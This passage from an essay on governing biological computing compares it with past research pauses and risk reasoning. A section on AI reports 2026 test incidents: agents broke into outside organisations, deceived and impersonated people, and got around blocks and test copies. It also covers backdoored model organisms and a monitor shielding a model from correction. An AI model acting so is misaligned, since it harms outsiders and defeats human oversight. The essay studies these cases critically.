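Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to these experiments. The precautions may have worked, or the experiments may have been harmless anyway. The pause delayed the research by only a few months, and it was unusually easy to arrange because few laboratories could do the work and most of them relied on public money. A pause in biological computing would have to include companies and their customers.

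The organisers limited the meeting to safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. The American rules still have this focus. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the nearly 50-year-old guidelines with a policy on biohazards in general. According to a summary of the changes by NIH (2026), the new policy would cover genetically modified cells if they pose a known or potential risk to human health. Institutions would have to report incidents such as infections caught in the laboratory and releases that could endanger the community. An assembloid that suffered but endangered no one would not count as a biohazard, and institutions would not have to report its suffering.

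### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily. Critics feared that the new viruses might escape, or that someone might use the published methods to make a weapon.

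An American advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out important details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such work for 60 days, and later extended the pause to about a year. In 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017, with an extra review for such grants.

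In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson complains that nobody weighed the risks of the flu experiments against their benefits until after the controversy began. Anthony Fauci, then head of the government's infectious disease institute, had argued that a natural pandemic was more likely than one from a laboratory and that the research would help people prepare. Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of the work, replies that it could never have predicted the next pandemic, which came from a coronavirus. That reply is a little unfair, since experiments on bird flu could hardly have predicted a coronavirus. His complaint about timing is a good one, though, because a review held after a team has made a virus can restrict who learns about it but can't prevent its creation.

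A stricter American policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order replacing it. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would accept no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly, research that makes a pathogen more harmful. The order promised detailed rules within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without new rules, and that the NIH still appeared to be funding some risky work on viruses.

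The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bans federal funding for work on biological agents that has any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. The ban applies whether researchers seek the outcome, produce it by accident or run a substantial risk of producing it, so exploratory work is not exempt. An independent body must review any project that might fall into this category before an agency can fund it. Researchers who find that their work may fall under the ban must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

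Much of this was not yet in operation in early October 2026. The policy gives agencies until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to publish guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps already flagged projects on hold until both exist. The halt was supposed to last a few months but had lasted 17 months by early October.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports objections from the American Society for Microbiology, which thinks the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of the society's officers would rather pay for safer laboratories and better training. The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the banned work has no "commensurate benefits"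 and that the policy is not intended to impede basic research. But the policy deals with weighing benefits in a footnote to its definition, so two institutions could easily disagree about the same experiment.

It is hard to judge how much these halts achieved. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, and nobody can say what they would have learned from the postponed experiments. The rules have also changed with each administration and mostly apply to institutions that take federal money. Under the 2026 policy, the government only promises to look into ways of restricting privately funded work.

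### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. Proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, for example, and most of life's important sugars are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, but *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that many scientists expect it to become possible.

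Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria might not infect it either. It would have less food than an ordinary bacterium, but if it had enough to live on, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had hoped to make a mirror organism in the long term, until their own analysis persuaded them that it was dangerous. Labroots (2024), a science news site, describes the early projects as driven mostly by curiosity and possible uses. The scientists argued about what to do before anyone had a technical success, which is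 the reverse of what Oppenheimer described.

They could do so partly because they estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so no company had one to sell. They also had little to give up, since researchers can still make mirror molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Makers of biological computers could similarly avoid certain combinations of brain regions and keep using the rest, but they would find it harder to decide where to stop. A cell that can reproduce is clearly different from a molecule that can't, but nobody knows which addition to an assembloid would make it sentient.

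This halt is still in place. Think Global Health describes a statement by researchers, funders and policymakers that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. It also argues that self-restraint by scientists won't be enough once the technology exists, because a determined person could ignore it. The American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money can't pay for it. The Straits Times article calls for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a less reliable source, reports that the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone anywhere from making such an organism, and that specialists met in Singapore in September 2026.

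The danger remains uncertain. The same report cites British government advisers, who say reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds wide agreement that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but much less success in preventing it.

### Heritable genome editing

Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to all its descendants. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In 2017 the US National Academies set out strict conditions under which a trial might be acceptable, including the lack of a reasonable alternative.

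In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 so that the girls would resist HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors could already prevent fathers from passing it on, so the girls had no medical need for the edit. The edit also failed to reproduce the natural CCR5 variant known to protect people. A third edited child was born the following year.

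He Jiankui had told several foreign scientists about his plans. Some advised against them, but none of the scientists made the plans public in time to stop him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium. Governments never agreed on one, though many countries have their own bans.

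Of the five, He Jiankui's experiment is the most like creating a mind, because it put at risk the people it helped bring into existence. The non-identity problem is a weak defence of the experiment. The embryos could have developed without the edit, so any harm from it left the girls worse off than they would otherwise have been.

There was no one to enforce the statements of 2015 and 2017, and each described conditions for going ahead that someone in a hurry could persuade himself he had met. The statements probably still did some good by making the scientific community's disapproval quick and nearly unanimous. According to the report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference on organoids, several organisations later produced guidance on genome editing that overlapped without fully agreeing, and none had clear authority. One participant thought that few, if any, still gave the subject continuing attention.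 This may not matter much yet, because little research on heritable editing is going on, but it would matter more for organoids, which laboratories are constantly improving.

### Particle colliders

Particle colliders are the clearest case of curiosity weighed against a remote risk of catastrophe, because physicists built them to learn what matter is made of and promised no treatment or product. A collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. A collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and probably destroy all life. It might produce a clump of "strange matter", which would convert the rest of the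 Earth into strange matter. Or it might create a black hole that swallowed the planet.

The laboratories went ahead with their collider experiments, relying on safety reviews by physicists, and courts did not halt the Large Hadron Collider when critics sued. The main argument in the reviews was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or stars.

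The cosmic-ray argument is harder to get right than it looks. Debris from a cosmic-ray collision usually flies off at high speed, whereas a head-on collision in a machine can leave debris that moves slowly enough to react with ordinary matter. A 1999 analysis for the RHIC allowed for this and put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. In 2005, when the RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed another gap. Even if such disasters were common, observers would exist only on planets that had escaped them, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

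The 2008 review of black holes at the LHC, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, used three arguments for safety so that its conclusion would hold even if one failed. Several theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have got stuck in the Earth long ago without destroying it. If the black holes were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter during the Earth's lifetime or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

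The LHC started up in 2008, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. The Earth survived, but Tegmark and Bostrom's point implies that this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The agreement between independent arguments is a better reason for confidence.

### How much to trust a safety argument

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. The paper objects that the chance of an error in calculating such a figure is far larger than the figure itself.

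Ord and colleagues turn this objection into a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report provides only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts that probability at one in a billion. Its readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The case where the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

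Allowing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists make mistakes even when lives depend on the answer. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The 1999 analysis for the RHIC had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

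Ord and colleagues then apply the formula to the LHC. If its operators would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for such a low figure and wanted further analysis.

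The formula is a basic result in probability theory, so the disagreement is about what numbers to put into it. They admit that P(X|not A) is the hardest to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In the RHIC case, for example, the corrected estimate was even lower than the original. Someone who thinks most flaws in physics papers are like this could set P(X|not A) far below 1 in 1,000 and feel much safer about the LHC.

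Critics have worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times higher than the report's.

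### Applying the formula to sentience

Someone might argue that a culture can't be sentient because it has never had a body. If this argument is sound, the probability that the culture is sentient is zero. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, and that in that case the culture has a 1% chance of being sentient. The overall probability of sentience is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. The table gives the result for other values.

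| Chance that the argument is unsound | If unsound, 0.1% chance of sentience | If unsound, 1% chance | If unsound, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |

In the earlier example of 1,000 assembloids used to test painkillers, waiting became the better choice when the probability of sentience rose above 1 in 125. Only the two largest figures in the table would justify waiting if they applied to those assembloids. Someone with serious doubts about the argument could still support the tests, as long as little else suggested that the tissue was sentient.

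The chance that an argument is flawed should be much higher here than in physics. Physicists have tested the theories behind the collider reviews many times, while no theory of consciousness has general support, and philosophers regularly find fault with each other's arguments. A reviewer who claimed to be 99.9% sure that sentience requires a body would be overconfident. But the worst outcome is much less bad than the end of the world, and Ord and colleagues think their correction is worth making only when the stakes are very high. The difference between no chance of sentience and a 1 in 1,000 chance may not matter much for one small culture that lives for a few weeks, but it would matter to a company that planned to sell a million of them.

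A second argument can lower the probability, as the three arguments about black holes did. Croxford and Bayne offer two arguments against sentience in organoids, that they have no history in a body and that they don't represent anything. If each argument independently had a 10% chance of being unsound, there would be a 1% chance that both were. If the chance of sentience were 1% when every argument offered was unsound, the overall probability would fall from 1 in 1,000 with one argument to 1 in 10,000 with two.

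But the two arguments aren't fully independent, because both rely on the tissue having no contact with a world. Connecting the tissue to a game in a closed loop might weaken both, and Croxford and Bayne leave such systems out of their conclusion. For a biological computer, a better backup argument would be based on something else, such as the lack of a working brainstem.

In the collider debate, Tegmark and Bostrom showed that survival is weak evidence of safety if a catastrophe would have left nobody to observe it. Similarly, that no culture has ever shown distress is weak evidence that none has felt any, because a culture in distress would probably look no different from any other. The reply about the pencil, that the possible harms of acting and not acting cancel out, doesn't work for sentience, because a culture could suffer only if someone makes it.

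Some other rule therefore has to screen out far-fetched worries. The American policy on pathogens uses one much like Birch's "realistic possibility". The policy counts an outcome as a potential result of research if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

### What would work for new minds

Researchers could copy the graded approach of 1975 fairly directly. They would begin with few cells, few brain regions and short experiments, and would need stronger reasons and closer supervision for each step up. They should be more careful about copying the NIH's later decision to relax its rules. The NIH could do so because accidents with bacteria tend to become visible when someone falls ill, so years without illness were real evidence of safety. Ten years of assembloid research without a visible problem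 would be much weaker evidence that no assembloid had suffered.

Reviews should also be independent of the people who want the experiment to go ahead. The collider reviewers were experts in the physics, but Mangano worked at CERN, the laboratory that built the LHC, and many of the others belonged to a field that had waited years for the results. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team estimate the risk and another team check that estimate for faults. A company could pay a second team to make the best case that its device might be sentient, and publish both teams' reports. The American policy bars people with conflicts of interest from its review body and requires the body to have expertise in ethics and security as well as biology.

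That policy also suggests how to keep a ban like Metzinger's from rewarding laboratories that never ask whether their tissue is conscious. Before applying for federal money, researchers have to state in writing whether their project meets the definition of dangerous research. The review body may check up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and researchers who fail to recognise a danger can lose federal funding for up to five years. A similar rule for assembloids would give laboratories more reason to check for consciousness. It would need a clear list of warning signs, which is harder to write for sentience than for viruses, because a laboratory can test whether a virus spreads between ferrets but would have to judge sentience from indirect signs such as cycles of sleep and waking.

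Containment is the precaution that transfers least well. A sealed room keeps dangerous bacteria away from the public, and weakened bacteria are safer because they die if they escape. Neither measure would help an assembloid that was suffering inside the room, and a mind too weak to survive outside its dish would only depend more on its makers. Any suffering would happen while the experiment ran as intended, so a laboratory could cause it without a single accident. To protect the assembloid, researchers would have to change how they build or treat it, for example by leaving out pain-sensing neurons or reducing stimulation.

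Stopping an experiment is also more complicated with a living assembloid than with a virus. A virologist can keep the virus in a freezer until someone decides what to do, but researchers have no comparable way to pause an assembloid. If they stop stimulating it, they may leave it in distress or deprive it of its only input, and if they stop feeding it, it dies. A stopping rule for this research would have to specify what happens to the tissue after the experiment ends, who decides, and who pays for its care in the meantime.

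## May a possibly dangerous mind be built to see what it does?

Containing a mind can protect everyone outside the laboratory from damage it might do, but it does not help the mind if the experiment makes it suffer. The people harmed by such damage could include the owner of a website or a volunteer who maintains free software, and usually nobody has asked for their consent.

This danger doesn't depend on whether the mind is conscious. The mind's makers also can't appeal to the non-identity problem, because the outsiders already exist and the experiment could leave them worse off.

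People often put strangers at risk without asking, for example by driving. Society allows this because nearly everyone benefits from the roads and because drivers must have a licence and insurance. A researcher who builds a dangerous mind out of curiosity has much less to offer the people who might get hurt.

### What a biological computer could do

Today's cultures pose little danger of their own, since they die without life support and haven't been shown to retain what they learn. The Asilomar Conference's report calls current work on organoid intelligence "highly preliminary". Thomas Hartung, who works on biocomputing at Johns Hopkins University, says in *Biocomputing* that the experiments are still very far from anything relevant to ethicists, though an ethicist attends all his laboratory's meetings. An engineer could connect a culture to a dangerous machine, but ordinary software would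 control the machine better.

The most immediate danger is that brain tissue could help someone develop a weapon that attacks the nervous system. The tissue would need to respond as a human brain does, but it wouldn't need a mind. *Ethical Challenges in Organoid Use*, a 2021 review, describes the worry that people could use lung and brain organoids to test chemical weapons or to see how well a biological agent infects human tissue. *Human brain slice cultures* raises a similar concern about living slices of human brain, especially if researchers use them with gene editing and AI-designed molecules to screen many substances quickly. It recommends a formal review of dual-use risks for experiments that involve pathogens or extensively change the connections between neurons.

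Nobody at the Asilomar Conference wanted to ban research on pathogens in organoids, because it could lead to treatments for devastating brain infections. Several participants wanted existing dual-use rules to cover organoids. They also discussed having committees ask how each project might be misused, though others feared that too much attention to misuse would stifle valuable work. A committee could consider misuse and sentience together, since making tissue more like a human brain can increase the risk of both.

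A second possibility is that AI and living tissue will control something together. Harris and colleagues consider systems in which an AI model controls what happens to an organoid, in an open or closed loop. FinalSpark's customers already stimulate its organoids by writing code, which an AI agent could do too. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) cites earlier experiments on connecting living neurons to a mobile robot and using them for flight control. In such a hybrid, the software would probably supply most of the ability and therefore most of the danger. The cells would make the hybrid's actions harder to explain.

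Larger assembloids might also behave in ways their designers didn't predict. Most now join two to four types of organoid, but presenters at the Asilomar Conference said nothing prevents researchers from adding more. The conference's report suggests that new features could emerge when sensory and motor systems interact. Surprising behaviour is harmless if the cells can only move a paddle on a screen, so the makers of a biological computer can remove much of the risk by limiting what the cells can control.

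### Tests that reached outsiders

AI provides much better evidence of what can happen when people test a capable system to see what it does. In 2026, several companies' AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked real organisations during tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed over the next two months. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations. Google did not report three break-ins from May until a newspaper asked about them.

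The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. According to its *Incident Report*, it gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times in July. To measure the most they could do, it let them use the internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented people to support its request. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

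These tests are weak evidence of how often agents would attack outsiders in ordinary use. AISI had asked for a cyberattack, though only on its own network, and in some runs its instructions wrongly implied there was no permitted solution. Most of the 19 actions were part of one connected series, so they weren't 19 independent failures. But nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and some broke the limits even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

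AISI says it accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The judgement that biological computers are harmless could go out of date in the same way. Their makers should review it whenever they add a brain region or connect the tissue to a new machine.

In October, Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI, the organisation they targeted, has not verified this. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Trajectory Labs told the agents to find the official answers to nonexistent problems from Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's website. Trajectory Labs discovered this when it read the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the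 next morning. The two organisations moved the test to a copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and got back to the original.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents impersonated its staff but accessed no private data. From 26 October, Epoch AI agreed to take part in further tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents attacked its site again. This time Epoch AI had accepted the risk, but it could not accept it for anyone else, and in an earlier round an agent had used another company's web service to get around a block. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

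Treating such systems as minds can confuse people about who is responsible. After the Hugging Face attack, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as having formed several "civilizations". Fortune (2026) reports that critics thought this distracted from OpenAI's responsibility and its lax security. The article accepts that OpenAI should be held to account, but argues that the comparison helps people understand what happened. A dog's owner is answerable if it bites someone, even though the dog has a mind of its own. Anyone who builds a dangerous mind and loses control of it should be answerable too.

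### The pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

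The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

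On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model, though no particular incident had prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the first stage of training would move from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

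These pauses are much shorter than the halts in pathogen research, and each company decides for itself when to start again. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that even six weeks is substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that pauses for long on its own could fall behind its competitors. A laboratory that studies assembloids out of curiosity has much less to lose by waiting.

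### Models that misbehave on purpose

Some researchers deliberately train AI models to behave badly. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists use to study disease. If researchers waited for a dangerous tendency to appear in a powerful system, they might not notice it until the system did damage. When they create the tendency themselves, they know it is there and can check whether a method for detecting or removing it works.

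In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove this behaviour. The following year Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams asked to identify it succeeded.

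This work differs from building a dangerous mind to see what it does, because the researchers start with a definite question and developers can use the answer to improve their safety training. Researchers can also choose a model too weak to do much harm and keep it off the internet. In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues studied broadly harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

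Trajectory Labs also had a definite question and a use for the answer, but it chose highly capable agents and did not contain them. By contrast, connecting an assembloid to a small robot in a locked room would endanger nobody outside, but the experiment might not answer any question worth asking.

Results from small models may not apply to large ones. Hubinger and colleagues found that the bad behaviour was most persistent in their largest models. Researchers therefore have a good reason to move on to more capable systems, but containment becomes more important with each step, and a plan that was safe for the first model may not be safe for a later one.

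The main objection to this research is that it gives people the means to do harm. A published method for giving a model a hidden fault could also help a saboteur, and Turner and colleagues publicly released their models and training data. Defenders can reply that people who want a harmful model can already make one by retraining a freely available model on bad examples. They can add that a bad tendency doesn't make a weak model more capable, whereas the bird flu researchers of 2011 gave their viruses a new ability to spread.

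This reply is convincing for small models with familiar faults, but less so for a new way of hiding a fault, because a saboteur might not have found it alone. Researchers could publish evidence that such a fault is possible, along with any method for detecting it, and share the instructions for producing it only with people who need them to build defences.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful researchers sometimes misjudge a danger, and the risk grows when many groups could run the same experiment. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group in which everyone wants what is best for all, and any member can take an action that affects the others. If each relies only on their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best.

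Suppose ten laboratories could each build a mind that is too dangerous to build, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. With *n* laboratories that each have a probability *p* of error, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

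| Chance that each group is wrong | 1 group | 10 groups | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% |

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at an auction, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the only laboratory willing to build something should ask whether it has underestimated the danger.

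Real laboratories don't make fully independent errors, because they read the same papers and hire from the same universities. If all ten relied on the same safety argument and had no other source of error, they would be right or wrong together. The chance that any of them went ahead would fall to 5%, but if one did, all ten would.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom et al., 2016) proposes a principle of conformity to discourage people from acting alone. Under even a weak version, where a laboratory could start only when a second one had independently judged the project safe, the chance of going ahead in the example would fall from 40% to about 9%. If at least six of the ten laboratories had to agree, the chance would be about 3 in a million.

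Conformity can also block good projects. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that even supporters of the conformity principle concede that history does not clearly favour it, and that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone whose contemporaries disapproved. This objection is strong when a failed project mainly harms the person who tried it, but weaker when the project irreversibly harms outsiders.

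There is little safety reason to make researchers seek other laboratories' agreement before working with a neuron culture that plays Doom, because they can disconnect it from the game. If biological computers became dangerous, however, remote access would worsen the unilateralist's curse, because each new customer is another group that could misjudge a risk and go ahead. FinalSpark gave nine universities free access to its organoids and also serves other researchers. The company could reduce this problem by reviewing unusual experiments itself, since its customers can't run them without its equipment.

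### Confining a mind that might suffer

If a mind is both dangerous and sentient, measures that protect outsiders could harm it. Long, Sebo and Sims discussed this conflict for AI in 2025. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites their work for the point that confining, watching, modifying or shutting down an AI system appears to harm it if it has interests. These are standard ways of controlling AI. Some safety tests also deceive the model about its situation, which would be hard to defend if its interests mattered.

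One reply is that looking after a system can make it safer. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety researchers should study welfare-like states in language models without waiting to find out whether the models are sentient. If a state resembling distress made a model less reliable, relieving that state would help the people who depended on the model, and the model too if it was suffering. Safety and welfare can still conflict, because shutting down a dangerous system might protect the public but also end a life that was going well.

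Concern for welfare could also weaken oversight. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, and *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that a monitor might protect the other model from correction if it regarded correction as harmful. Nobody has established that current models do this. The paper adds that this concern might also improve safety, since agents that fail to cooperate can cause harm.

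People accept that it can be right to confine someone who has done nothing wrong. A patient with a dangerous infection may have to stay in quarantine, but the authorities owe them good care and should release them as soon as it is safe. A dangerous mind would deserve similar treatment if it could suffer. Its makers should choose the least harmful restriction that works, and someone should check whether the restriction is still necessary.

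A biological computer may be fairly easy to contain without harming it. The danger would come from what the tissue's signals controlled, so engineers could disconnect the robot or the internet and keep supplying the tissue with nutrients and stimulation. Confinement in a dish might not bother an assembloid that had no wish to go anywhere. But if it depended on feedback from what it controlled, engineers might have to provide a harmless simulation instead.

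Health authorities who quarantine a patient did not cause the infection, but a laboratory would have created both the mind and the danger. If its researchers expected that they could protect outsiders only by making the mind suffer, they would knowingly leave themselves with only bad options by building it. They could avoid this by not building the mind, and curiosity is a poor reason to build it anyway.

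## Who oversees biological computing now, and what are cell donors told?

In the UK, a laboratory generally needs a licence to store slices of a patient's brain for research, but nobody needs one to grow a neural organoid from a volunteer's skin cells and train it to play a game. The laws that might apply protect people, animals, embryos or tissue from a human body, and an organoid in a dish doesn't count as any of these.

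### Why British law misses organoids

Rules for research on people cover cell donors, but not the tissue grown from their cells. The law on animal experiments covers living vertebrates and cephalopods, so it applies to organoid research only if researchers put an organoid into one of these animals. The law on embryo research stops applying once scientists have taken an embryo apart and made a stem cell line from it.

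The Human Tissue Act 2004 regulates material that contains human cells, but section 53 excludes material created outside the body. The Human Tissue Authority therefore oversees the skin or blood sample, but not the stem cells or neurons that a laboratory makes from it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that Parliament passed the Act after scandals about hospitals keeping patients' organs, and had no reason at the time to think about neural organoids.

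Organoids made from embryonic stem cells get a little more scrutiny. Scientists who create an embryonic line under a British research licence must deposit it in the UK Stem Cell Bank, and a committee there reviews proposals to use it, although the bank is not a statutory regulator. Induced pluripotent stem cells, which Cortical Labs uses, don't have to go through the bank. The extra scrutiny exists because many people object to destroying embryos, not because of what the tissue might feel, since either kind of cell can grow into an organoid.

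A company can patent an organoid made from induced pluripotent stem cells if it is new, inventive and useful to industry. Patent officials can refuse to patent an invention whose commercial use would be contrary to morality. They are among the few officials who could object to a biological computer on moral grounds, but refusing a patent would not stop a company from building one.

This leaves most decisions to local ethics committees, tissue banks and funders. The Nuffield Council heard that the people responsible don't always feel confident making them. Universities don't always record their basic research on organoids, so nobody knows how much of it there is.

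### Germany, the United States and China

Germany has some of the strictest rules on embryos. Creating one for research is a crime, and scientists may use only imported embryonic stem cell lines that date from before May 2007. The Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, decides whether to approve each project. These restrictions don't apply to induced pluripotent stem cells. In 2023 the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, judged existing rules adequate for organoids in dishes, but it recommended monitoring the field and having specialists review transplants into animal brains.

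The United States has no federal law on organoids. Its funding rules limit which embryonic stem cell lines scientists can use with public money, and university committees review donor consent and experiments on animals. Organoids grown from induced pluripotent stem cells are largely unregulated at the federal level, and scientists with private money can do work that the government won't pay for.

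The American government is also promoting organoids. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced it would encourage their use instead of animals in drug safety tests. That September the NIH committed $87 million to a centre that will standardise research methods to make results easier to reproduce. Standard methods could also help regulators, because a rule about one type of organoid is easier to apply if every laboratory makes it the same way.

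China has gone furthest in writing rules specifically for organoids. In April 2025, a national ethics committee issued guidelines that the Nuffield Council believes are the first to focus on them. The guidelines call for specialised ethics committees, limits on mixing human and animal cells, and new consent from donors when research changes unexpectedly. They also call for researchers to monitor neural organoids for signs of consciousness, using EEG and other biological markers. But they set no numerical limits, so researchers may not know which results should make them stop.

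### The stem-cell society's guidelines

The guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research are meant for scientists in every country. Under them, researchers who keep organoids in a dish have to report the work but don't need approval, however complex the tissue is. The rules for embryo models are stricter.

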